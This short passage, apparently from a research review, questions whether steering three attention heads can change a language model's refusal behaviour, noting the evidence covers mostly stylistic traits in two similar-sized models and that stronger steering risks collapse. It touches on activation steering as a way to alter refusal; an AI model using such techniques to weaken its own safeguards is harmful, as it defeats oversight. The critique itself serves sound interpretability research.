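The evidence for steering only a few heads so far comes from two models of similar size and covers mostly stylistic traits, not refusal. If refusal depends on many heads or layers, steering three heads may have little effect, and raising the strength to compensate could cause the collapse that the method is meant to avoid.
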